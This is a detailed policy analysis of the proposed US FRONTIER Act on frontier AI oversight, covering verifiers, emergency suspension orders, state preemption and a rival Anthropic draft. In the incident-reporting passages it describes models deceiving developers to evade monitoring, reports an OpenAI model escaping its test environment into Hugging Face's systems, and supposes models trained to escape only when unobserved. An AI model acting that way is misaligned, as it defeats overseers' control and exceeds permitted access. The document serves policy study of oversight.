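A company must meet both the revenue and spending tests to move up a tier. King objects that a research venture could therefore spend well over $10 billion and avoid an IVO because it had no revenue yet, and proposes that meeting either test should be enough. Without revenue, the same venture would also not count as a large developer, so it would need no safety framework or audit. If it also released nothing, its only remaining duty would be to report incidents.

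The definition of an affiliate creates a similar gap, probably through a drafting error. The bill adds a developer's revenue and spending to those of its affiliates, but it defines affiliates as companies linked "through an intermediary". On a literal reading, if a rich parent company owned a laboratory directly, only the laboratory's own revenue and spending would count.

The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new official who would run the system, must review the thresholds at least every two years and may raise them but not lower them. The review must consider improvements in algorithms, but as MIRI's criticism of the Romney bill showed, such improvements are mainly a reason to lower the compute threshold, which only Congress could do.

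### Reports on releases and incidents

Every frontier developer would have to publish a report before or when it deployed a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report would cover practical matters, such as the model's languages, intended uses and restrictions, as well as the results of any catastrophic risk assessment. Developers could redact trade secrets and security details but would have to send the Under Secretary the full version.

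The risk part of the report may be empty for companies in the lowest tier. The bill requires it to cover assessments the developer conducted under its safety framework, but only large developers must have a framework. A smaller developer could comply by listing its model's languages and release date and stating truthfully that it had made no such assessment.

The incident reports ask more of small developers. Four kinds of event count as a critical safety incident:

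- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of the model;
- the model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The last kind excludes tests designed to provoke deception, so a developer can test for deception without having to report each time it occurs. Three of the four kinds of incident don't require that any harm occurred. The 72 hours start when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also alert a law enforcement agency within 24 hours of discovering the incident.

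An accident in the week of the bill's introduction shows why the sponsors cared about disclosure. An OpenAI model broke out of its testing environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face published its account five days before OpenAI did, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Houchin called it "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors", according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026).

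The bill does not define "loss of control", so it is unclear whether it covers every such escape. *Congress moves at tech pace* interprets the phrase to include any model that leaves its test environment, and calls for Congress to say so explicitly. The post also warns that a developer might reduce the number of reports by training its models, even by accident, to attempt an escape only when nobody is watching.

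A report only has to give the date, why the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use, unless the Under Secretary's regulations require more. The bill does not let the Under Secretary subpoena documents or question staff. For a very large developer, the Under Secretary could order a new IVO assessment after an incident, which would be a reasonable substitute for an investigation. This option is not available for smaller developers because they have no IVO.

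The bill also sets no specific rules for containing a model. In August, Subramanyam was trying to add some (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

### Frameworks, yearly audits and registration

A large developer would have to write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document that explains how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework would have to cover the levels of ability the company treats as dangerous, how it tests for them, how it protects model weights, and how it decides whether to deploy a model or use it internally. About every three months, the developer would also send the Under Secretary a summary of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally. Covering internal use partly addresses a weakness in the Romney bill and S. 2938, which concentrated on deployment.

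California already requires companies to publish frameworks, but very general statements can satisfy its law. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) gives xAI's "barebones" framework as an example. Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), was writing about the June draft and valued the power it would give to set minimum standards by regulation. The bill keeps that power and gives the Under Secretary 180 days to use it.

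Once a year, an outside auditor would check whether the developer had followed its framework. The auditor needs relevant expertise but no federal licence, and neither company may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but the payment cannot depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days.

This audit checks whether a company keeps its promises, so it could reward companies that promise little. If a framework commits a developer to test "where appropriate" whether its models could help with biological weapons, an auditor will struggle to find a breach. The audit's value therefore depends on how strict the minimum standards are. A developer that breaks its own framework violates the Act and could be fined up to $1 million a day.

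The registration requirement is worded like a licensing law but is weaker. A large developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement only identifies the company, its offices, its main owners and three contacts, and the Under Secretary cannot reject a complete one. A company that ignored the rule would owe $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, a small sum for a developer that has spent $1 billion in three years. The Attorney General could also ask a court to order compliance.

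### One assessment, step by step

If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, the Under Secretary would have until 28 August to write the licensing rules. An organization that wanted to become an IVO would then submit a plan describing its tests and methods, how it would prescribe repairs and check them, how it would keep up with new technology, and the qualifications of its staff and subcontractors. To grant a licence, the Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan was adequate to ensure that the models it assessed met the bill's safety standard. The second requirement would be demanding because an IVO could inspect a model but not change it.

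Very large developers would have a year to hire an IVO after the first IVO with room for a client was licensed. If that happened on 1 January 2028, the deadline would be 1 January 2029, and the first reports might not arrive until that summer. The bill sets no deadline for the first licence, so the duty would never begin if nobody qualified. Americans for Responsible Innovation expects the market to take years to set up, according to its statement *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*.

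The developer chooses its IVO and must give it timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The developer may impose only narrow security and confidentiality rules that protect business secrets, and the IVO must describe any serious limit on its access in its report. The IVO decides how often to report, but must do so at least once every six months. Its assessment covers internal use as well as released models.

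Suppose the IVO delivers a report on 1 March 2029. The developer and the Under Secretary receive it at the same time, so the company cannot keep a bad finding to itself. The report identifies any weaknesses and recommends fixes, and a senior person at the IVO signs it. By 15 March, the developer must tell the IVO in writing what it has done or intends to do in response. The IVO then has seven days, until 22 March at the latest, to give its opinion on whether those actions are enough. By 31 March, the developer must file a post-assessment report with the Under Secretary, including the IVO's opinion, and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the original assessment. It does not have to publish the opinion.

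If the IVO concludes between reports that an earlier favorable finding no longer holds, it must send a supplemental report within seven days. The exchange that follows takes at most 21 days instead of 30. If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours for a possible emergency order.

None of these steps clearly requires the developer to make the repairs. The fines apply to a company that fails to hire an IVO, denies it access or misses a filing. A company that files on time and attaches an opinion that its plans are inadequate has complied with the section. Bullock raised this problem with the June draft and wanted Congress to add a clear enforcement power. The bill does require the Under Secretary to make rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license", which might create that duty. But the phrase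 appears among the rules for IVOs, and a developer would argue that it applies only to them.

### A licence for the verifier, none for the model

The only licences in the FRONTIER Act are for IVOs. A very large developer could release a new model as soon as it had published the release report. It would not have to show the model to its IVO first or get approval from the IVO or the Under Secretary. Only an emergency order could keep the model off the market.

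Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that this leaves the first decision about a dangerous model to a company with "a strong incentive to release" it. The bill avoids the delay that critics of licensing fear, but it still faces the other main objection to licensing, that there is no agreed safety test. The Under Secretary must know what a good test looks like to decide whether an applicant's methods are good enough to ensure acceptable risk. The advantage is that several IVOs could try different methods at once, and the Under Secretary could compare their results before settling on any of them.

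### Weighing benefits against catastrophic risk

An IVO assesses whether the developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both.

The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. The single-incident limit, which was not in the June draft, excludes slow or scattered damage. For example, a model that independently carried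 out a thousand unconnected thefts of $2 million each would do $2 billion of damage without creating a catastrophic risk.

The comparison with benefits is a much looser limit than it may sound. A model might bring $50 billion in benefits but have a 10 percent chance of helping someone kill 10,000 people. The expected loss would be 1,000 lives, or $13 billion at $13 million a life, which is close to the figures federal agencies use in cost-benefit studies. The benefits would be almost four times as large, so the model would pass, although hardly anyone would find that risk acceptable. An IVO could refuse to put a dollar value on lives or could give extra weight to disasters, but the bill does not require it to do either.

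A model that passes also wouldn't need further safeguards, even cheap ones. If another $1 million of testing would halve the danger in this example, the developer could skip it, because the benefits already outweigh the risk. A standard that required every reasonable precaution would require that testing. And since more useful models have larger benefits, the bill would allow more danger from the systems that are likely to be the most powerful.

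It is reasonable to weigh benefits against risks, as drug regulators do, because a rule that allowed no risk would forbid every frontier model. But the bill doesn't specify whose benefits count. A patient who takes a drug gets most of its benefits and bears most of its risks, but a model's benefits could go to its customers and owners while people who never used it die in a pandemic that it helped to start.

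The numbers would also be uncertain. Two honest IVOs could differ a hundredfold on the probability of an attack that has never happened, and developers would often give the higher estimates of benefits. The standard therefore serves more to decide who makes the judgment than to measure risks and benefits. In the top tier, the developer judges first and an IVO reviews that judgment. No outside body has to apply the standard to other developers.

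### How an IVO loses its licence, and when people can sue it

The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence after finding that the IVO's plan was materially misleading, that it departed from the plan in a way that seriously impaired its work, that it is no longer independent of the industry, that its methods have become obsolete, or that it broke the Act's rules on assessments.

One ground for revoking an IVO's licence is that models it verified fail the safety standard, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate repair that the developer ignored. This gives an IVO a reason to record its concerns, because a documented warning could later save its licence. It might also lead IVOs to recommend too many repairs, though that would be less dangerous than staying silent about problems.

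Lawsuits would add very little pressure. If a catastrophic risk came true, a licensed IVO would be immune from all claims for loss connected with a model it had assessed, except claims over death or serious physical injury that it caused by willful misconduct. Plaintiffs would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases, and could not demand documents until the IVO had a chance to ask the court to dismiss the case. The bill borrows its definition of willful misconduct from a law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products.

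The exception does not cover property damage. If an IVO deliberately hid a flaw and the model then caused $5 billion in damage without injuring anyone, the property's owners could not sue the IVO. The bill forbids IVOs from knowingly misrepresenting their findings, but its fines apply to developers, not IVOs. Besides losing its licence, a dishonest IVO would mainly risk prosecution under the general criminal law on false statements to the government.

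Without some immunity there might be no IVOs, because a small testing firm could not pay for a disaster that cost billions, and few insurers would cover it. That is a reason to protect IVOs from lawsuits over honest mistakes, but not over property damage they knowingly helped to cause.

### Would developers shop for lenient verifiers?

The developer picks and pays the IVO. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* calls this a key design flaw, because an IVO that wants clients has a financial reason to go easy on them. Even King's argument for the bill gives some support to this worry. King expects competition to reward excellence because no developer wants an IVO that is slow, incompetent or expensive. But a company in a hurry to release a model may well regard a thorough IVO as a slow one.

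Carbon markets use a similar arrangement. Project developers hire auditors to check how much pollution their projects have prevented, then sell credits for it. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Flawed third party audits undermine the credibility of carbon offset markets* describes a review of projects that had substantially overclaimed credits. Of the 33 auditors certified by Verra, a body that issues such credits, 21 had audited at least one of these projects. The reviewers chose the projects because they were bad, so this figure isn't an error rate, but the failures were too widespread to blame on a few careless firms. Unlike most carbon registries, which earn money from issuing credits, the Under Secretary would have no financial reason to tolerate lenient IVOs.

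The FRONTIER Act has safeguards against this. Each report goes to the Under Secretary at once, so a developer could not erase a strict IVO's findings by firing it. The Under Secretary could also order another licensed IVO to repeat an assessment, and a lenient firm would risk its licence if the second result was much worse. Bullock thinks auditors under Illinois's law will tend to compete to cause their clients the least trouble, but that strong federal licensing rules could prevent this. Congress's audit office would report every year on whether IVOs were still independent and whether there were enough of them.

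The small size of the market works against those safeguards. With about five clients in the country, an IVO might get most of its income from one and could close if it lost that client. If only two or three IVOs existed, the Under Secretary would also hesitate to revoke a licence, because the remaining firms might not be able to take on the extra work. The people best qualified to run an IVO will often have worked for the companies they inspect, and some will presumably still own shares in them.

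The text is also less strict with IVOs than with ordinary auditors in the tier below. It bars large developers from tying an auditor's pay to the result, but it has no such ban for IVOs and leaves their conflicts of interest to regulation. It also does not require developers to change IVOs after some years or to explain why they dismissed one.

Much depends on the Under Secretary, whose office the bill creates in one line of its definitions. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the bill provides no funding and no special power to hire experts. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary without Senate confirmation. The office could charge large developers a fee, but only to cover the cost of the register. It would have 180 days to write the rules for IVOs and frameworks. It would then have to check the work of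 firms whose staff would probably be paid far more than its own.

LawAI would replace the system with compulsory liability insurance. An insurer that misjudged a developer would lose its own money, so it would have a better reason to be careful than a verifier paid a fee. But an insurer pays only up to the policy limit, so it has little reason to distinguish between a disaster that costs ten times that limit and one that costs a thousand times that limit. Insurance would therefore work best for moderate losses, while the bill is mostly about extreme ones.

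A simpler remedy is to stop developers from choosing their own IVOs. Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets Integrity Failures in the VCM* (2025) recommends that an independent body assign auditors in carbon markets. Commerce could similarly assign IVOs and pay them from a common fund financed by developers. The Under Secretary probably could not impose this by regulation, because the bill requires each developer to "retain" an IVO, which implies a choice. Congress would have to change that sentence and add a way to collect the money.

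## The FRONTIER Act: emergency orders, state laws and the reception

An IVO that found a model dangerous could only report it. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the model's development, deployment or internal use by emergency order. Most of the argument over the bill has been about Section 9, which would prevent states from enforcing some of their own rules on the same dangers.

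### What the Secretary would have to find

Before issuing a full order, the Secretary must find that a model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The power covers every frontier developer, including those too small to need a safety framework or an IVO. The Secretary could also limit an order to barring particular users or purposes, closing one channel of access, or requiring stated safeguards. A model that is dangerous mainly when it controls other software might therefore stay available as a chatbot.

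The word "imminent" limits the Secretary less than it seems to. The House text defines the phrase it appears in as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of mass casualties or over $1 billion in damage. A risk can therefore qualify even if the disaster itself is not close. The Secretary could argue that a model that might help someone make a pathogen in two years presents such a risk today. A court might still give "imminent" its ordinary meaning, but a statute's own definition usually prevails.

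Unlike an IVO, the Secretary also doesn't have to weigh the model's benefits. A model could satisfy its IVO because it was extremely useful, and the Secretary could still suspend it.

The finding must give the facts and main reasons in writing. If the Secretary has published methods for judging such risks, Commerce must first prepare a technical assessment that applies them. But the section doesn't require the Secretary to publish methods, so a Secretary could avoid the assessment by not doing so. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary for AI Security but doesn't need that official's agreement.

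### One order, day by day

In an emergency the Secretary can start with a provisional order, which needs only a "preliminary determination" of the risk. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first. The Secretary can skip that step if the danger leaves no time, but must explain why in writing and promptly offer the developer that chance afterwards.

Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order and both sides use nearly all the time they have.

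| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The Secretary serves the provisional order, which takes effect at once |
| 3 | Last day to send the order to four congressional committees |
| 10 | The developer requests an expedited hearing, on the last day it can |
| 40 | Last day for the Secretary to hold the hearing and decide |
| 43 | The Secretary issues a final order, which replaces the provisional one |
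| 45 | The provisional order would have lapsed on this day without a final order |
| 133 | The final order lapses unless the Secretary has renewed it |
| 223 | A 90-day renewal lapses unless the Secretary has renewed it again |

The sooner a developer asked for a hearing, the sooner the decision would be due. If it asked on day 2, the decision would be due by day 32, and the provisional order would lapse a week after the decision. If it never asked, the Secretary could issue a final order once the ten days had passed. Renewals are unlimited, but each needs a new finding based on the facts at that time.

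The Secretary can issue a final order only after the hearing decision and before the provisional order lapses, which leaves five days in this example. After that, the Secretary could not issue a final order, because one requires a provisional order still in force, and could not serve a second provisional order without materially different facts. This protects developers from an official who stalls, but a missed deadline could also lift the restrictions on a model that was as dangerous as before.

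Each order must state the conditions for lifting it and describe any fix that could remove the danger. The Secretary must lift the order once the developer meets those conditions or the risk has passed, and has 14 days to answer a developer's request to lift it. The Secretary must publish final orders and renewals, with redactions, but not provisional orders, so customers could lose a model for six weeks without an official explanation.

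### Copies, new versions and penalties

A developer could easily evade an order that covered only one set of weights. Unless the Secretary provides otherwise, an order therefore also covers any version made by altering those weights, for instance through further training, compression or merging with another model. It also covers later models trained in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs, a technique called distillation that developers often use to make a small model imitate a large one. The automatic rule would miss a model distilled before the order, but the Secretary could add that model by name.

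These rules cover more models, but not everyone who has a copy. An order binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows about the order and acts together with them. It would not bind a stranger who had already downloaded the weights. An order could therefore stop the developer of an open-weight model from distributing more copies, but existing copies could keep running.

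Violating an order could bring a fine of up to $10 million a day, ten times the maximum for the bill's main reporting duties. That may not deter the largest companies. A model that earns $10 billion a year brings in about $27 million a day, so its developer could pay the fine and keep most of the revenue. The criminal penalties matter more to such a company, because anyone who willfully violated an order, or directed someone else to, could go to prison for up to ten years. The Attorney General could also get a court order requiring compliance without proving irreparable harm, which plaintiffs usually have to show.

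### What a court could review

The developer would first appeal to the Secretary, who issued the order. The Secretary, or a hearing officer chosen by the Secretary, would hold the hearing, and the Secretary would make the final decision. The developer would see all the information behind the order, and the Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supports it.

No court could review or pause a provisional order until a final order replaced it, unless the developer argued that the law itself was unconstitutional. A company could lose 45 days of sales, about $1.2 billion for the model in the last example, before a judge looked at the evidence. Section 8 provides no compensation if the order proves baseless. An official with a weak case could use a provisional order to pause sales for six weeks and then let it lapse.

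After a final order, the developer can sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which must set a schedule within ten days. The order stays in force during the case unless the judge suspends it. The judge can overturn it only if it is arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Under that standard, judges ask whether the official considered the evidence and reasoned sensibly, and they may uphold a decision they would not have made themselves. If a company ignores a final order and the government sues, the company can't defend itself by arguing that the order was invalid.

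Few judges could assess an unfamiliar weapons risk overnight, which is a good reason to keep them out on the first day. Excluding them for the whole 45 days is much harder to justify, because a judge could check within two weeks whether the Secretary had any real evidence, and the order could stay in force during the check.

### The only way for federal officials to stop a model

The case for a formal procedure became stronger on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export-control powers to bar Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use its Fable 5 model. In practice, as Bullock describes, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from the public, and it got no due process. The Center for American Progress noted that this came less than two weeks after an executive order that disclaimed any mandatory licensing, and argued that the administration's actions together amounted to a licensing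 regime.

The Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) calls for written notice, a chance to respond, fixed timelines and an appeal, so that officials could not shut companies down "on verbal claims". It also warns that if disclosing a vulnerability leads to a recall, companies may disclose less next time.

Section 8 would provide most of that procedure. Its exclusivity clause would make emergency orders the only way for any federal officer, "including the President", to limit a developer's work on, release of or use of a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could not rely on another law unless it expressly referred to section 8. Any other action on this ground would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue to stop it.

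If the bill had been law in June, Commerce would have had to put its reasons in writing, tell Congress within three days and offer Anthropic a hearing. It would also have had to conclude that Fable 5 could contribute to mass casualties or $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The vulnerability might not have been serious enough to meet that test.

But the clause is easier to avoid than it looks, because it applies only when catastrophic risk is all or a substantial part of the reason for acting. An administration could repeat the June order and say it wanted to keep sensitive technology away from foreigners. The developer would then have to prove that this was not the real reason, and courts tend to defer to the executive on national security.

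The government would mainly lose a backup. It would lose little speed, since a provisional order can take effect the day the Secretary signs it. But any order would depend on one Cabinet member, who "may" issue it and is never required to. Bullock, writing about the June draft, noted that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had generally been skeptical of AI safety concerns. A president could instruct or replace a reluctant Secretary, but the NSA could not act alone, even if its staff understood the danger better.

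It is also unclear what the FBI could do if a model running on its developer's servers were attacking a hospital network. Agents might justify seizing the servers as part of a criminal investigation, but the developer could argue that the agents acted in substantial part because they feared a catastrophe, which would make the seizure unlawful.

The exclusivity clause also makes a missed deadline far more dangerous. If a provisional order lapsed because the Secretary was late, Commerce could not repeat it on the same facts, and no other official could use a different law instead. The procedure is still a clear improvement on what happened in June, and developers have a fair claim to it. Congress could keep the procedure and reduce this risk by letting the Washington court extend a provisional order for a few days.

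### Which state laws would fall

Obernolte has long wanted federal law to override state AI laws, and Bullock reports that Obernolte spent months looking for a Democratic partner before he persuaded Trahan. Section 9, the result of that bargain, would forbid states to adopt or enforce laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits and verification concerning those risks, and incident reporting. The section-by-section summary from Trahan's office lists the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as examples of what Section 9 targets.

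The word "new" makes even that uncertain. All three laws already exist, and California could argue that duties in force since January 2026 are not new. The sponsors presumably mean any duty beyond those in the Act. The bill supports that reading because it bars states from enforcing their laws as well as adopting them. Listing the three laws in the bill would settle the question without years of litigation.

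Several kinds of state law would survive:

- laws of general application that don't target AI developers;
- rules for the businesses and people who use AI, such as privacy, consumer and civil rights laws;
- laws protecting minors from AI systems;
- rules on a state government's own purchase and use of AI.

The first exception should let injured people keep suing developers under ordinary negligence law, but its outer limits are vague. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* finds very little agreement among experts on what "generally applicable" covers, beyond laws that do not single out AI.

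States would also help enforce the federal rules. A state attorney general could opt in to receive developers' reports and sue over violations of the disclosure and verification duties, though a federal lawsuit over the same violation would take priority. In June the sponsors presented this arrangement in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* as one national standard with both federal and state enforcement. Only the federal Attorney General could enforce an emergency order.

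Section 9 leaves states more room than its critics suggest in one respect. A state law that directly required a safeguard, such as a reliable way to shut a model down, would not clearly fit any of the three areas, though developers would argue, perhaps successfully, that it conflicted with the federal scheme. A state could not license frontier models for catastrophic risk, because the audit category includes any approval required before release.

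In other respects the section covers too much, because its limits apply to developers of any AI model, while the federal duties begin at 10^26 operations. A state could not require the developer of a smaller model to disclose its tests of whether the model helps with biological weapons, even though no federal rule would require it.

The incident-reporting category has a similar problem because it covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" and isn't clearly limited to catastrophic ones. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) warned that drafting problems could extend preemption to laws on AI's dangers to patients and consumers. One example might be a state law requiring developers of diagnostic software to report errors that injured patients. The sponsors could fix much of this by limiting section 9 to frontier models and catastrophic incidents.

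### Preemption without the federal duties

Preemption would take effect immediately, before most of the federal rules meant to replace the state ones. If the bill became law on 2 January 2027, the day before this Congress ends, states would have to stop enforcing their frontier laws that day. Large developers would have until 2 January 2028 to publish their federal frameworks and hire their first auditors, and the IVO assessments would begin after that. For up to a year, a developer could legally take down the framework it had published under California law.

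The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which works on auditing, supports the bill but wants state laws to remain until their federal replacements are ready, according to *What They're Saying*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

Critics also worry that a court could strike down the federal disclosure duties but leave Section 9, which those duties justified, in force. Neither the federal government nor the states could then require the disclosures, and the gap could be permanent. A developer could challenge the duties under the First Amendment by arguing that the government may not force companies to speak. One such challenge succeeded in 2024, when a federal appeals court held that part of a California law requiring social media companies to report on their content rules was probably unconstitutional. A court that strikes down one part of a law normally leaves the rest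 in force, unless it concludes that Congress would not have passed the rest alone.

A developer that disliked all such rules would have a strong reason to bring that case. It might not get the outcome it wanted, because the sponsors' summary describes preemption as matched to the functions that the Act takes over, which suggests that the two belong together. To avoid leaving the question to a judge, the bill needs a sentence that makes preemption in each area depend on a working federal duty in that area. A standard severability clause would make the problem worse, because it asks courts to save the rest of a law.

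The June draft's preemption would have expired after three years, but the introduced bill's has no end date. ARI's president, Brad Carson, objected that the bill would be "permanently tying the hands of states". A permanent rule is more tolerable when it is narrow, but this one would fix the limits of state law while the technology is changing quickly.

### The missing protection for whistleblowers

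An emergency order also depends on someone telling the Secretary about the danger. An IVO would have to do so, but only about five companies would have one. Other developers would send their incident reports to the Under Secretary, whom the bill does not require to pass them on. At a smaller developer, an employee might be the only person willing to report the danger. That employee could use the bill's confidential reporting channel, but the bill would not protect them from being fired because the sponsors dropped the June draft's ban on retaliation.

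Restoring the old wording would help only a little. Bullock had criticized the draft for protecting only employees who reported a violation of federal law. State laws, including California's, already protect those employees, and much of the work that could endanger the public is legal. Bullock preferred the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill by Senator Chuck Grassley (R-Iowa), because it would also protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, health or national security.

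California's whistleblower rules for frontier developers would probably survive section 9, because that section concerns disclosures by companies, not by their staff. The rules would not protect an engineer in a state without such a law.

### Reactions to the June draft

The discussion draft met strong opposition, mostly over preemption. DLA Piper noted that it would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development of" any AI model, even laws unrelated to catastrophic risk. Bullock expected courts to look at what a state law did in practice, so a state could not save a rule about training by rewording it as a rule about use. On that reading, the draft would have displaced a Texas ban on developing AI intended to produce child sexual abuse material, and possibly many states' safety rules for chatbots that children use. Bullock thought the draft had the best federal safety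 framework yet but would be "net-negative" with that preemption.

More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a bipartisan letter against the draft's preemption of state laws, King reports in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, appreciated the attempt but thought "the states should continue to lead", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, strongly opposed the draft.

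Industry was more positive. TechNet, an association of technology executives, called the draft "a constructive starting point".

### Reactions to the introduced bill

Narrowing the preemption changed several minds. The consumer group Public Knowledge had opposed the draft because it would have kept states from passing even light transparency rules, but it endorsed the July bill as "the best proposal (so far)", according to *ICYMI* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Bullock now called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", although he expected passing it to be "a pretty heavy lift". Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI found it "meaningfully better" than the draft but thought important issues remained. Trahan's office collected these comments, so the sample is favorable, though many of them include reservations.

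ARI welcomed the changes but did not endorse the bill. In August, ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argued that no law or proposal required a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks, and that each of the three leading developers had retreated from or worked around its own commitments in the past two years. The bill's IVOs would judge whether safety practices are adequate, but the first claim is defensible because the bill does not clearly oblige a developer to make the repairs that an IVO recommends.

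Support also came from people who usually distrust regulation. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation praised the bill as "light-touch" because it covers only a handful of companies. His colleague King wants the House to pass it with a wider definition of a frontier model, which could include models trained with less computing power if they scored high enough on tests of dangerous abilities.

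TechNet's president, Linda Moore, welcomed "the continued evolution of the conversation" and promised to keep talking to the sponsors, but took no position on emergency orders, IVOs or preemption.

### The record in Congress

Subramanyam, one of the cosponsors, said in the announcement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte that he wanted a bill that "can actually pass this Congress". LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), in a record from September, lists no action after the bill's referral to two committees on 23 July, and neither committee appears to have held a markup since.

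The committees did act on other AI bills. On 25 June the House Science Committee approved a different Obernolte bill, which would establish CAISI, the testing office, in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). That bill would not place the FRONTIER Act's duties on developers. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor.

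No senator appears to have introduced a companion bill. Cruz, whose committee would probably handle one, was writing his own bill with Thune and Klobuchar. The FRONTIER Act will expire on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

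## Anthropic's draft bill and what AI companies asked for

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. The draft is a rival to the FRONTIER Act, which would regulate Anthropic and other AI companies. Politico cited three people with knowledge of the effort, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026). No member of Congress appears to have introduced the draft, but it carries weight because Anthropic presents itself as the developer most willing to accept tough rules. A lawmaker could easily take its proposal as the most the industry would tolerate.

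### The framework behind the draft

Anthropic had published the ideas behind its draft bill on 10 June. It asked Congress to require independent safety tests for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and to give the government legal authority to block or delay deployments that posed catastrophic risks (Quartz, 2026). It also asked Congress not to block state AI rules unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on those risks, according to the Miami Herald.

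The compute threshold in that framework is a tenth of the one in S. 2938 and the FRONTIER Act. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Anthropic, December 2026) that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. A law with the higher threshold would not count these as frontier models.

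Two days after Anthropic published the framework, the Commerce Department's export-control order forced the company to withdraw Fable 5. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* noted that Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over its designation as a supply chain risk and was preparing to go public. These events may explain why Anthropic, after asking for a government power to block models, drafted one that officials would find hard to use.

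### How the draft would work

Independent evaluators would assess developers' models and practices for catastrophic risk. They would have to register with the Commerce Department but would not need a licence. A developer could pay its evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it to Commerce.

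To suspend a model, Commerce would have to petition a federal court and make a detailed case separate from the evaluator's findings. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other agency or official could suspend a model.

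Under Anthropic's draft bill, an evaluator that concludes a model can guide an amateur through making a pathogen has 72 hours to report it. The Commerce Department then has to check the finding and write and file a petition, and the developer may keep the model available until a judge rules. The FRONTIER Act also gives an IVO 72 hours to report, but it would let the Secretary of Commerce sign a provisional order on the day the report arrived.

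### Four differences from the FRONTIER Act

| Question | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks the evaluators? | Commerce licenses them and can revoke a licence | Evaluators certify themselves |
| Who can stop a model? | The Secretary of Commerce, with court review after the final order | A federal court, if Commerce petitions it |
| Who can update the standards? | Commerce, by regulation | Only Congress |
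| What may states do about catastrophic risk? | No new duties on disclosure, outside audits or incident reports | Broadly the same limits, and no suspension of a model by a state legislature or court |

Both texts would let developers pay the people who examine them, which gives examiners a reason to be lenient. Under the FRONTIER Act, examiners could lose their licence, which counters this incentive. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects that, without this threat, auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point" (quoted in Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*). Registration's one advantage is speed, since evaluators could start work soon after enactment, whereas the market for IVOs might take years to develop. But Congress could get the same benefit by registering evaluators at first and licensing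 them later.

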